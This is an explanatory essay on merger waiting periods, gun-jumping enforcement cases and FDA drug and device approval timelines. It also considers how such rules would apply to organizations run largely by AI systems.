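# Mandatory waiting periods and pre-clearance as a brake on organizations, including AI-run ones

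## How merger waiting periods work and what agencies do during them

Some laws make an organization wait, or get official permission, before it may do something that would be hard to undo, such as merging with a competitor or selling a new drug. The delay can give officials time to examine the plan, or give other people time to respond. Lawmakers wrote these rules for organizations run by people. An AI-run organization, in which AI systems make and carry out most decisions, could prepare and act much faster, so the same wait might affect it quite differently.

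In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies that agree on a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ), and to delay closing the deal until a waiting period ends. The wait supports an older prohibition, section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly.

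The FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* says that before 1976, companies often closed doubtful deals before the agencies had time to study them, and consumers bore the harm during the long lawsuits that followed. Even when the government won, the principles courts follow in granting remedies often kept them from splitting up the merged company. Supporters of the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act likened that task to "trying to unscramble an omelet," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026).

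### The clock, step by step

The process starts with a filing, which is required only for deals above a certain size (at least $133.9 million in 2026, per the law firm Katten (2026)). Such deals make up around 15 to 20% of American deal activity, according to an FTC analysis cited by the Congressional Research Service. Buyer and seller normally both file data on the transaction, their industry and their own businesses, and the buyer pays a fee. A 30-day wait begins once the filing is complete. The wait is only 15 days for sales out of bankruptcy and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to the target's shareholders. Until the wait ends, the parties may not close the deal and the buyer may not start running the target.

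Both agencies receive every filing, but only one investigates any given deal. Their staffs consult and "clear" the matter to one agency. According to the FTC's outline of the process, that agency gathers non-public information from the parties and others in the industry after the matter is cleared. So any days the agencies spend deciding who takes the case come out of the 30-day waiting period.

The parties may ask the agencies to end the first wait early. If the agencies agree, they publish a notice, which is often the only public trace of a filing that the law otherwise keeps confidential. If nobody acts, the wait expires and the parties may close. If staff have questions as the deadline nears, the buyer can withdraw its notice and file again, which starts a new wait and gives staff more time without the burden of a full investigation. An FTC rule, explained in the agency's notice *Premerger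 Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements*, lets the buyer do this without paying a second fee only while the first wait is running and before the agency has demanded more information.

That demand, the second request, is the agencies' main tool. It calls for business documents and data on products, market conditions and the deal's likely effects. Staff may also interview company personnel, sometimes under oath. The parties can't close until both have "substantially complied" and a further 30 days have passed. For cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales, the further wait is 10 days and starts when the buyer complies, whether or not the seller has. The FTC has estimated that a second request costs $4.3 million and adds 7.9 months on average, according to Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update*.

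The length of this second stage depends largely on the parties, since the last 30 days do not begin until they have handed over what the agency asked for. The handbook chapter *Merger Investigations* explains that while they collect it, the agency interviews customers and rivals, analyzes the evidence and forms a view of the case. Slow compliance therefore gives the agency time beyond the statutory 30 days. If a company could answer a second request within days, as one run mostly by AI systems perhaps could, the agency would lose most of that extra time and have only the 30 days to read the same mass of documents.

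Timing agreements partly close this gap. The parties promise to wait longer to close than the statute requires, usually because they hope to settle the agency's concerns without a lawsuit. Law360's *DOJ Looks To Streamline Some Merger Reviews* reported that DOJ introduced a new model agreement in July 2026 as part of an effort to reach the key issues sooner. Under DOJ's optional "Expedited Consideration", the parties first produce a small set of documents on the points most likely to decide the matter. DOJ then commits to decide roughly five weeks later whether to close the investigation, narrow it or continue it in full, according to *DAMITT Q2 2026* (2026), the law firm Dechert's tracker of merger investigations.

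When the last waiting period ends, the parties may close unless a court has ordered them not to. The HSR Act therefore differs from pre-clearance, which forbids an act until an authority approves it. An American agency that wants to stop a merger has to sue and persuade a judge. For example, Henkel, the maker of Loctite adhesives, proposed in April 2025 to buy the company behind Liquid Nails, its main competitor, for $725 million. The FTC sued in December, the trial opened on 13 July 2026, and after seven days of hearings the court permanently blocked the purchase. The judge relied heavily on the companies' ordinary business documents, in which each named the other as its top competitor, according to Legal 500's *Global M&A Trends* (2026).

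A merger can still be challenged after the waiting period ends. The agencies may challenge even a completed deal, though they rarely do, and others can sue as well. DOJ closed its review of Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery in June 2026, and a month later 12 states sued to block the deal. According to Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026), the states settled in September in exchange for commitments on film releases and newsroom independence, and the deal closed on 6 October, the day after a Supreme Court justice refused a group of consumers' emergency request to halt it.

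### What staff can do in thirty days

The initial 30-day waiting period gives agencies enough time to screen deals but seldom enough to judge them. According to the handbook chapter *During the Initial Waiting Period*, the FTC's Premerger Notification Office first checks that each filing meets the technical requirements, and where both parties must file, a reviewer generally waits for the second form and reads the two together. Staff look for signs that the companies compete and settle which agency takes the case. They then have the rest of the 30 days to ask the parties to provide documents voluntarily and to question others in the industry. The FTC (2023) has called these deadlines "extraordinarily short".

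Outsiders can matter a good deal at this stage, because the form contains only what the merging companies know and choose to include. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Chancery Invalidates Buyer Termination and Orders Specific Performance* describes a merger that both parties thought carried little antitrust risk. The buyer had just broken off talks with a competitor of the target about integrating their products, and the competitor complained to the FTC without the parties' knowledge. Staff developed a new theory of harm based on the complaint, issued a second request and, after a "quick look" at some of the material, demanded full compliance. The buyer then tried to abandon the merger, but the Delaware Court of Chancery ordered it to keep its promise to seek clearance.

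The agencies investigate only a small share of the transactions reported to them. Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, and the agencies had the power to issue a second request in 1,944 of them. Of those 1,944, one agency cleared the other to open an initial investigation in 189 (9.7%), and 41 (2.1%) led to a second request, 20 from the FTC and 21 from DOJ. Over ten years the share with second requests has stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. Larger transactions are more likely to receive one, but the likelihood is high only for the very largest.

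| Value of the deal | Deals | Initial investigation | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100–150 million | 61 | 11.5% | 0.0% |
| $150–200 million | 286 | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| $200–300 million | 195 | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| $300–500 million | 236 | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| $500 million–1 billion | 548 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 599 | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 52.6% | 21.1% |
| All | 1,944 | 9.7% | 2.1% |

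The same FTC report lists 18 enforcement actions. The FTC went to court over three transactions and settled three by consent order, and the parties abandoned another two. DOJ litigated two and filed settlements alongside its complaints in two more; the parties abandoned another two and restructured four after DOJ raised concerns. Two of the 18 transactions had no HSR filing. The other 16 equal about 0.8% of the year's eligible deals, although some of them will have been filed in an earlier year.

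The few deals that go into a long investigation take far longer on average than the 60 days of the two statutory waits. Dechert's *DAMITT Q3 2026* (2026) reports that significant American investigations that ended in the first nine months of 2026 lasted an average of 10.1 months, down from 12.3 months in 2025. That puts 2026 on pace to be the fastest year since 2018. Thirteen investigations ended in those nine months, and none led to a lawsuit. Dechert advises companies to allow another 6 to 12 months, for a total of 16 to 22, if they want to keep the option of fighting an adverse decision in court.

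These averages mostly cover investigations that had some public result. Akin's *Agency Time Report Vol 5* (2026), from another law firm, reports that the agencies opened an average of more than 52 second-request investigations a year between fiscal years 2021 and 2024, but reported only 16 enforcement actions in 2025. Most second requests end without a public result, so it is harder to know how long they take.

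In Europe, too, the fixed review period is the smaller part of the wait. Two deals that the European Commission cleared with conditions in the second quarter of 2026 each had a standard first-phase review of 35 working days, without extension. They took about 7.8 months from announcement to decision because the companies notified the Commission roughly five months after signing. In both systems, much of the remaining time goes to preparation and negotiation, which have no statutory time limit.

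### Would a fuller form make the wait more useful?

If legislators will not lengthen a short, one-month waiting period, an agency can try to start it better informed. The FTC tried this with the first full overhaul of the HSR form since the Act began. Its June 2023 draft would have raised the average time to prepare a filing from 37 hours to 144. The final rule of October 2024, which all the commissioners voted for, dropped several items, including draft transaction documents and data on categories of employees. The Congressional Research Service gives the FTC's estimate for the final version as 68 hours. The court that later heard a challenge to the rule understood the FTC to concede that costs had roughly tripled, which makes sense if the 68 hours are added to the original 37.

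The new form took effect on 10 February 2025. Filers had to explain the reasons for the deal and describe supply relationships between the parties, products still in development, the people who would have influence over the merged company, and certain acquisitions of the past five years. The last requirement was aimed at "roll-ups", in which an investor buys many small competitors one at a time. The FTC's main reasons for the new form were that staff would catch harmful mergers they had missed with the old form, finish investigations sooner, and write narrower second requests. These reasons stemmed from growth in the number of filings. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the House of Representatives had expected the Act to cover about 150 mergers a year, and that the agencies now often received more than 150 filings a month.

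Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued in January 2025, arguing that the rule imposed heavy costs on every filer and did little to help staff decide where to issue a second request. Steptoe's *Update On New HSR Rule* (2025) explains that the agencies had previously sought this kind of information only from parties whose filings raised concerns. The American Hospital Association objected that companies would have to submit more than the agencies "could feasibly review in 30 days," as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Chamber of Commerce sues FTC over 'unlawful' premerger changes*. The worry is fair, because filings came in at about 15 per working day in fiscal year 2025 and a longer form helps only if staff read it within the 30 days.

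On 12 February 2026 a federal district court in Texas vacated the rule. The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate", which the judge read to mean that the benefits must reasonably outweigh the costs. He put the costs at about $139.3 million a year and called the claimed benefits "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated." The FTC had not identified any illegal merger that the new form would have prevented during the 46 years the old one was in use. Some 92% of reported deals prompted no investigation, so every filer would bear the cost of the new form when at most 8% of filings could yield a benefit. The court added that the FTC had failed to consider cheaper ways to get the same information, such as voluntary submissions and better-targeted second requests.

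The FTC replied that second requests are themselves expensive, but its own figures give that argument little support. A second request costs companies $4.3 million, so the new form would have to spare them about 32 a year to cover its cost. The agencies issued 41 in fiscal year 2025 and 37 in 2023. The case for the form therefore has to rest on the harmful mergers it would catch. The court asked for evidence of this, which is hard to collect because a harmful deal that passes the first screen unnoticed leaves no file. The FTC could still have reviewed completed mergers that later raised prices to see what the old form had failed to reveal, but the court found no such showing.

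The share of deals with second requests fell from 3.0% in fiscal year 2024 to 2.1% in fiscal year 2025, and investigations became shorter in 2026, although Dechert's *DAMITT 2025 Review* had warned that the new rules might lengthen them. These figures can't separate the effect of the new form from that of new leadership, which took over both agencies in the same months and said it wanted quicker reviews. The form was also not in effect for the first four months of fiscal year 2025.

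The Fifth Circuit refused on 19 March 2026 to suspend the ruling while the FTC appealed, and the old form came back into use immediately, though companies may still file on the new one. Six days later the agencies asked the public to comment on a possible new rule. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, urged the FTC on 8 May to pursue the appeal vigorously. The FTC instead asked the court to pause the appeal, and the court did so through 31 December 2026, with status updates every 60 days, as MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026) reported. In November the appeal was still on hold and the FTC was reviewing the comments, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*.

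The agencies lose less in practice than the litigation suggests. Katten notes that staff can still ask for the same information voluntarily during the first wait and compel it through a second request. But they no longer get it on the first day for every deal, including deals they would not have thought to ask about. Some members of Congress have preferred to lengthen the first wait. A 2022 bill would have extended it from 30 days to 120 for everything except tender offers, and Khan also called for a longer period.

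### Does the wait stop bad deals or delay good ones?

Judged by the number of deals, the waiting period mostly delays harmless mergers. Around nine in ten draw no investigation. Agency practice also suggests this, since in fiscal year 2019 the agencies granted early termination in 1,107 cases, more than half of the transactions reported that year. They suspended early termination in February 2021 and resumed it only when the new filing form took effect four years later. They granted none of 780 requests in fiscal year 2023 and 265 of 911 in 2025. During the suspension, many companies must have waited a full month that staff would previously have cut short.

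A month is a short delay, but critics sometimes cite a much longer one. ACT | The App Association's *M&A Review in the AI Era* (2026), published by a trade group with an interest in easier deals, argues that months or years of review can prevent innovation outright where companies need quick access to data, talent and computing power. It cites the 12.3-month average for 2025, but that figure comes from significant investigations, and only one eligible deal in 47 received even a second request in that fiscal year. Ordinary filers pay the fee, complete the paperwork and wait up to 30 days.

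In some cases, though, the wait kept two competitors apart long enough for a court to rule or the parties to settle. In August 2025 the FTC challenged a plan by Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart devices, to buy JenaValve. Edwards had bought JenaValve's closest rival the day before it signed the JenaValve deal, and the second purchase would have put the only two companies with ongoing clinical trials of a particular heart valve under one owner. A court granted a preliminary injunction and Edwards gave up the deal. If the deal had closed first, the FTC would have had to ask a judge to separate two merged research programs. In another case, the FTC failed to block GTCR's purchase of Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices, but the suit prompted the parties to sell part of the overlapping business.

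Such cases support the idea that notice preserves a remedy. They provide less evidence of deterrence, the idea that companies drop bad mergers before proposing them because they expect to lose. The FTC report says the agencies' ability to obtain timely relief has "significantly improved" since the program began in 1978, but it offers no comparison with the earlier period, and the FTC is assessing its own program. The low rate of challenges doesn't show whether the law deters bad mergers, because the rate would be low either if the law had frightened off the worst deals or if few companies had ever wanted to make them.

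The abandoned deals are ambiguous too. The agencies count the four from fiscal year 2025 as enforcement actions and say they try to include only deals in which their review had revealed a competitive concern, but no judge ruled on any of them. A company facing ten months of review and perhaps another year in court may drop a lawful merger because its financing will not last or its key staff are leaving, and outsiders would find it hard to tell this from dropping an unlawful one.

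## What companies may not do while they wait

Between signing and closing, merging companies plan how to join their computer systems, decide which offices to keep and try to stop the target from losing value. The law allows most of this, but it forbids the buyer from taking over the target early, which lawyers call gun-jumping. A buyer can do this without receiving any shares.

The HSR Act covers anyone who will "hold" another company's shares or assets, which the FTC's rules define as having beneficial ownership of them, directly or through agents and other go-betweens. Beneficial ownership means having the substance of ownership, whoever has the legal title. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025) gives the practical signs: controlling the target's routine business decisions, taking on or rejecting its contracts, obtaining its competitively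 sensitive information, and sharing in its gains and losses. Officials weigh these signs case by case, and a buyer that shows enough of them during the waiting period has legally already made the acquisition.

### Where planning ends and control begins

A buyer that has agreed on a price has a fair interest in how the target is run before closing, since a careless seller could strip the business or sign bad contracts. Merger agreements therefore usually restrict what the target may do during that time. The judgment that settled the XCL case binds only the companies in it, but it shows which restrictions the agencies accept. Those companies may agree that a target will operate in the ordinary course of business and avoid steps that would seriously reduce its value. They may not make the target get the buyer's approval for ordinary activities and spending, or delay its normal sales and development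 work.

The judgment sets similar limits on sharing information. Buyers may study a competitor's confidential data to check the price or plan the integration, but only with antitrust lawyers supervising and a confidentiality agreement in place. Employees directly responsible for pricing, marketing or selling a competing product may not see the data, and the buyer must delete or destroy it if the deal falls through. Companies often meet such conditions with a "clean team", a small group that may read the sensitive material and has no part in running the competing business.

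The standstill, meaning the duty not to carry out any part of the deal during the wait, does little to slow preparation. Demetriou notes in *FTC secures record USD5.68 million gun-jumping penalty* that companies may plan their integration during the wait as long as the buyer does not control the seller's routine decisions. They can have a complete plan ready to carry out on closing day. An AI-run organization might finish that plan in hours but would still have to wait to use it.

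The buyer's rights to approve spending are the hardest clauses to judge. *Gun-jumping in M&A*, by the law firm White & Case, advises against approval thresholds that are low compared with the target's usual investments or with the sums that already needed its board's approval. The law firm Gibson Dunn points out in a memorandum on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that many of the approvals at issue in the XCL case are typical of oil and gas deals. But in the Department of Justice's view, such agreements may break the law even if they are common in an industry.

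### XCL, Verdun and EP Energy

On 26 July 2021 the oil producer Verdun agreed to buy EP Energy for about $1.4 billion. EP competed with Verdun in the Eagle Ford area of Texas and with XCL, Verdun's sister company under the same management, in Utah's Uinta Basin. XCL was to take over and pay for EP's Utah operations. The companies made the required HSR filings, and the government's complaint concerns what they did while they waited. They later settled without admitting the allegations.

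The buyers had made early control a condition of their bid. The purchase agreement barred EP from starting any operation expected to cost more than $250,000 without their approval, and made no exception for ordinary business. That threshold was less than 0.02% of the purchase price. EP also asked permission to hire field workers and to make smaller purchases, such as gauges.

On the afternoon of the signing, an EP executive asked XCL to confirm that EP should shut down all its planned fracking until the deal closed, and XCL did. Both sides knew that EP had sold more oil than it could now deliver, and the buyers had agreed to bear the cost. When EP ran short in September and October, XCL filled the gap from its own supplies or with oil it bought on the open market, and EP's customers began to contact XCL directly about their deliveries. In Texas, Verdun told EP to raise prices for some customers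 because it thought they were below the market, and EP did so. A Verdun employee had worked from files that EP had shared for the buyers to assess the deal. Executives at both buyers also received a daily report on EP's operations.

XCL let EP resume drilling around 17 August, after the companies realized that the FTC would investigate the merger in full. The other approvals and exchanges continued until 27 October, when the companies amended the agreement and EP began running its own business again. The government counted 94 days of violation, from the signing to the amendment.

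The review lasted until 25 March 2022. XCL and EP were two of only four significant producers in the Uinta Basin, so the FTC required the companies to sell all of EP's Utah operations, including the wells XCL had spent weeks directing, to another producer, Crescent Energy. The waiting period had failed to keep the companies separate, but the FTC could still have EP's Utah business sold as a going concern, which would have been harder after a full merger.

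The Department of Justice (DOJ) sued on 7 January 2025, more than three years after the alleged conduct ended, and filed a settlement the same day. EP agreed to pay half of a $5,684,377 penalty, and XCL and Verdun agreed to pay the other half together. The FTC called it the largest gun-jumping penalty in American history. In May, the DOJ asked the court to enter the judgment (*Unopposed Motion and Memorandum of the United States*, 2025), and Mondaq's *The Toll Of Non-compliance* reports that the penalty was confirmed that month.

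### Legends, Altice and Canon

In an earlier American case, the buyer handed work to its target rather than giving it orders, as XCL and Verdun did. Legends Hospitality, which provides services to stadiums and arenas, agreed in November 2023 to buy the venue manager ASM Global for $2.35 billion. Six months earlier, Legends had beaten ASM to a contract to run a city-owned arena in California, which ASM was then managing. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2024), Legends decided during the wait to leave the arena with ASM. On 7 December 2023, it signed a first agreement for ASM to book events there.

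The DOJ argued that by making this choice before the wait ended on 29 May 2024, Legends had taken control of part of ASM's business. It cited emails from before the filing, including one in which the chief executive of Legends wrote of a North Carolina contract that he did not "want to both be bidding". Legends settled for $3.5 million. The case matters because the alleged harm was not visible at the arena, where the same company stayed in charge when a competitor would otherwise have taken over.

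Under EU law, a breach can occur even earlier. The standstill lasts until the European Commission clears the deal, and a buyer breaks it by gaining "decisive influence", which JD Supra explains as the ability to determine the target's strategic commercial behavior. The telecoms company Altice's agreement to buy PT Portugal gave it vetoes over the target's pricing and many contracts of modest value. The Commission fined Altice €124.5 million in 2018, half for failing to notify the deal in time and half for carrying it out before clearance.

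The European Court of Justice upheld nearly all of this in November 2023. It held that signing the contract could itself breach the standstill, because the contract gave Altice the possibility of decisive influence, even if Altice never used it. After two reductions on appeal, the fines came to about €115 million. White & Case called the double fine "a bit like double jeopardy", since the same conduct had broken both rules. The Court answered that one rule requires companies to notify a deal, while the other forbids them to carry it out before clearance.

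Canon tried to solve the problem by buying Toshiba Medical in two steps, with an interim holder between Toshiba and itself. Such a structure lets a seller part with a business before the review ends, while the buyer can say it does not own the business yet. Under an American rule, the agencies disregard any arrangement made to avoid the HSR Act and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million in 2019. Mondaq's *FTC Secures Record USD12 Million Penalty For HSR Avoidance* says theirs was the only case this century to use the rule until July 2026.

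In that month's case, Edwards Lifesciences and Genesis MedTech agreed to pay $12 million. The agencies alleged that the companies had split the price of JC Medical, JenaValve's closest rival, to avoid filing. The waiting period therefore never started. According to Steptoe, the FTC said Edwards was motivated by fear that a filing would delay closing while it was negotiating for JenaValve.

### What a breach costs

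The XCL penalty was about 0.4% of the price of EP. The law caps penalties by the day, and at the time the cap was $51,744 for each company in breach. Over 94 days that comes to about $4.9 million per company, or $14.6 million for all three. Even the maximum would therefore have been only about 1% of the deal. The same sums for the other recent American cases look like this:

| Case | Deal value | Days in breach | Penalty | Share of deal value | Share of maximum penalty |
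|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legends (2024) | $2.35 billion | 175 | $3.5 million | 0.15% | 39% |
| XCL, Verdun and EP (2025) | $1.4 billion | 94 | $5.7 million | 0.4% | 39% |
| Edwards and Genesis (2026) | $140 million | 721 | $12 million | 8.6% | 16% |

The Edwards penalty is a much larger share of the deal's value because the deal was small and the breach lasted nearly two years. National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026) describes the penalty as lenient compared with Canon's, which it puts at around 75% of the maximum. The DOJ said it accepted less than the maximum in both the Legends and XCL cases partly because the companies were willing to settle.

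A company deciding whether to break the rule would also multiply the penalty by the chance of getting caught. That chance is unknown, because nobody knows how many breaches go undetected. If it were one in ten, the expected cost of the XCL breach would have been about $570,000 for the three companies combined, or 0.04% of the price, and any larger benefit from early control would have made the breach profitable. The buyers evidently valued that control highly, since they refused to drop it in negotiations and promised to cover EP's losses.

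Enforcement has been rare. The Legends case was the first American gun-jumping case in seven years, according to *Gun Jumping* (2024), a summary of an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BakerHostetler (2025) reports that the FTC had not taken part in one since 1999. The small number of cases could mean that most companies obey the rule, but the agencies also have trouble detecting breaches because few deals get an investigation deep enough for officials to read the companies' emails. The Edwards breach came to light only through a second request about another deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty*. Customers and competitors cannot sue for a breach of the HSR Act, although other antitrust laws may help them.

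The XCL case should have been easier to detect. The companies had to submit the purchase agreement with their filings, so the agencies had the approval clauses from the start. Even so, the buyers kept their approval rights for three months.

For a large buyer in the United States, the fine alone is a weak deterrent. But XCL, Verdun and EP must also run a compliance program for ten years, train staff every year and open their records to government inspectors, and a further breach could put them in contempt of court. European fines are far more threatening because they can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to Competition Policy International.

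### If software made the decisions

Existing law could easily handle some cases in which software ran both companies and the two systems exchanged data during the wait. If the target's purchasing system needed the buyer's system to approve each large order, the arrangement would match the clause in the XCL agreement. In Europe, the power to refuse could be enough to break the rules, even if the buyer's system approved every request.

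It is less clear how the law would treat two systems that did not ask each other for approval but could see each other's orders and stock, and set their prices accordingly. The companies might soon behave like one business even though neither gave the other instructions. Access to sensitive information is one sign of beneficial ownership, and in the XCL complaint prosecutors objected to daily reports because they gave the buyers an almost live view of EP's sales. But XCL and Verdun also gave EP instructions, so the case did not test whether information alone can amount to control. Prosecutors might do better to treat the exchange as unlawful coordination between competitors. Simpson Thacher (2025) notes that they can pursue gun-jumping this way, although they did not in the XCL case.

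Clean teams would need rethinking too. They keep certain people away from certain data, and the XCL judgment refers to "any employee" responsible for pricing or sales. A company that used one AI system both to assess a target and to set its own prices would have no such employee to exclude. If the company had trained the system on the target's data, deleting the files after a failed deal would not remove what the system had learned. Regulators would probably have to require separate systems with separate memories, and a log of all the data each one had read.

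Good logs could make enforcement easier. The government built the XCL and Legends cases largely on emails in which executives described what they were doing, and a full record of data requests and approvals might be better evidence. But the companies would have to preserve that record and hand it over unaltered, and the agencies already have trouble getting complete, unaltered copies of ordinary documents. In 2025 the DOJ obtained $1.1 million from the home-care company Amedisys for falsely certifying that it had fully answered a request for documents. The DOJ has also sued the investment firm KKR, alleging among other things that it altered documents in its HSR filings.

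The American penalty is also poorly suited to fast organizations because it is calculated by the day. XCL halted EP's drilling plans on the day of the signing, but the maximum penalty depended on how long the buyers' control lasted. Software with the same access might reprice every contract in an afternoon and then hand back control, and at the current rate each company would face a maximum penalty of $53,088 for that day.

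## Drugs and devices: approval that depends on evidence

A merger waiting period expires on its own, but a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however long that takes. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that the drug is safe and effective, and most of the delay comes from producing that evidence.

### From the first dose to approval

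Before a company tests a new drug in people, it must file an investigational new drug application (IND), which describes the animal results, the manufacturing process and the first planned trial. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency agrees, unless the FDA imposes a "clinical hold". The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, also bars the company from shipping the drug to the trial's investigators during the wait. The FDA uses the time to check that the trial would not expose its subjects to unreasonable risk, according to Kansas State University's *FDA Investigational New Drug (IND)*.

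This first step works much like a merger waiting period. The company usually learns that it may proceed when the wait ends without an FDA objection, according to the ethics-review company WCG. During the 30 days, an ethics board may review and approve the trial, but the company may not recruit participants, according to Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities*. After the wait, the FDA has more power than the merger agencies because it can place a hold on a trial already under way without first persuading a judge.

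The trials normally run in three phases. The FDA's public guide to drug development gives typical sizes and lengths:

| Phase | Main purpose | Participants | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety and dosage | 20 to 100 | Several months |
| 2 | Early signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years |
| 3 | Proof of benefit, rarer harms | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years |

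If the results are good, the company submits a new drug application with the trial data, the proposed label and manufacturing details. The FDA first takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within 6 months, or about 12 and 8 months after submission. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

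If the FDA misses its review goal, the drug still cannot be sold legally. The agency can also meet the goal by sending a letter that lists the application's problems, and the company may then need to run another trial. Emergency authorization and accelerated approval let the agency act on less evidence at first.

The economists Joseph DiMasi, Henry Grabowski and Ronald Hansen estimated in 2016 that successful drugs took about 97 months on average to go from the first human test to approval. Companies spent about 81 of those months on trials and preparing the application, and the FDA spent the other 16 reviewing it. Even an instant FDA decision would therefore have shortened this period by only about a sixth.

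An AI-run organization could write its application in an afternoon and answer the FDA's questions in minutes. But a trial that measures how many patients are alive after a year takes at least a year. The organization could test many drugs at once, but each drug would still need its own patients and follow-up. This makes an evidence requirement harder to outrun than a fixed wait, as long as the evidence has to come from events that happen slowly.

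### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

The review goals date from 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide faster. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet the goals, but the fee program needs Congress's renewal every five years, so the agency had good reason to meet them.

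Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether this pressure affected the quality of decisions. Using records that went back to 1950, they found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines once the goals took effect. They then compared drugs submitted since January 1993 that were approved in the last two months before the deadline with those approved at other times. The drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

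These estimates are imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the increase could be modest or very large. FDA staff, including the economist Clark Nardinelli, disputed the data in a letter to the journal. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, which Carpenter published with different colleagues in 2012, again reported the bunching and a higher rate of safety problems, and suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion inside the agency.

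Drugs approved after the deadline did better than those approved just before it, which suggests that haste causes some of the harm. If the only problem were that difficult drugs take reviewers longer, the drugs approved after the deadline should have done at least as badly. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a company whose drug misses its date may use the extra months to fix a fault or add a warning to the label.

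Studies of review speed in general are also divided. Mary Olson (2008) linked faster reviews to more serious side effects, whereas Grabowski and Richard Wang (2008) found no such link. The bunching is the firmest of these findings, and it shows that a deadline can affect the timing of an agency's decisions even if missing it has no legal consequence.

### The cost of making patients wait

The strict American rules owe much to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Under a 1938 law, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA acted. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who received the thalidomide application in 1960, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. The company withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors abroad had identified the danger. Congress then replaced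 automatic approval with explicit FDA approval of each drug and required companies to prove that their drugs work.

Long trials still reveal problems in drugs that looked good in earlier trials. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had seemed promising in phase 2 but disappointed in phase 3. Most failed to show the expected benefit, and several proved unsafe. A fixed wait after phase 2, however long, would not have revealed these problems without the larger trial.

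The opposing case is that patients suffer and die while useful drugs are being tested, and that some useful drugs never appear because testing costs too much. The economist Sam Peltzman made this case in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used earlier trends to predict how many new drugs would have reached the market without the 1962 law, and found that the actual number was less than half of that. He also concluded that ineffective drugs had not been a large enough problem before 1962 to justify the loss. Overall, he thought the law cost patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines would.

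Peltzman's estimate is based on the assumption that the law caused the whole decline in new drugs. The number of new drugs also fell in other countries in the same years, so part of the decline probably had other causes. He also judged a drug's value largely by how well it sold, which is a poor guide when doctors and patients can't easily tell whether a drug works.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews that began in 1992 saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to drugs. They estimated the harm at about 56,000 years of life, deliberately making the extreme assumptions that the faster reviews were to blame for every drug later withdrawn for safety reasons and that those drugs had helped nobody. Their method leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but the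 gap is wide enough to make a good case for faster reviews.

The reforms Philipson and colleagues studied mostly paid for more people to read the same kind of application, so the results don't show that the FDA should ask for less evidence. Peltzman's complaint was about the trials themselves, an issue Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat took up in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov and colleagues weighed the harm of approving a bad drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, and calculated which chance would do the least harm for each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which kills quickly and has few treatments, it was 23.9 to 27.8%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2 to 1.5%, stricter than the convention. By their calculations, a single standard of proof will be too strict for some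 patients and too lax for others.

Reviewers have reason to err on the side of delay. The victims of a bad drug can be found and counted, and may testify before Congress, but people who die because a drug arrived a year too late usually don't know that it would have saved them.

### Three routes for medical devices

Medical devices range from bandages to pacemakers, and the law requires much more evidence for some than for others. The most demanding route, premarket approval (PMA), is for high-risk devices. The maker must provide valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Under the 510(k) route, the maker only has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. De Novo review is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no such predecessor.

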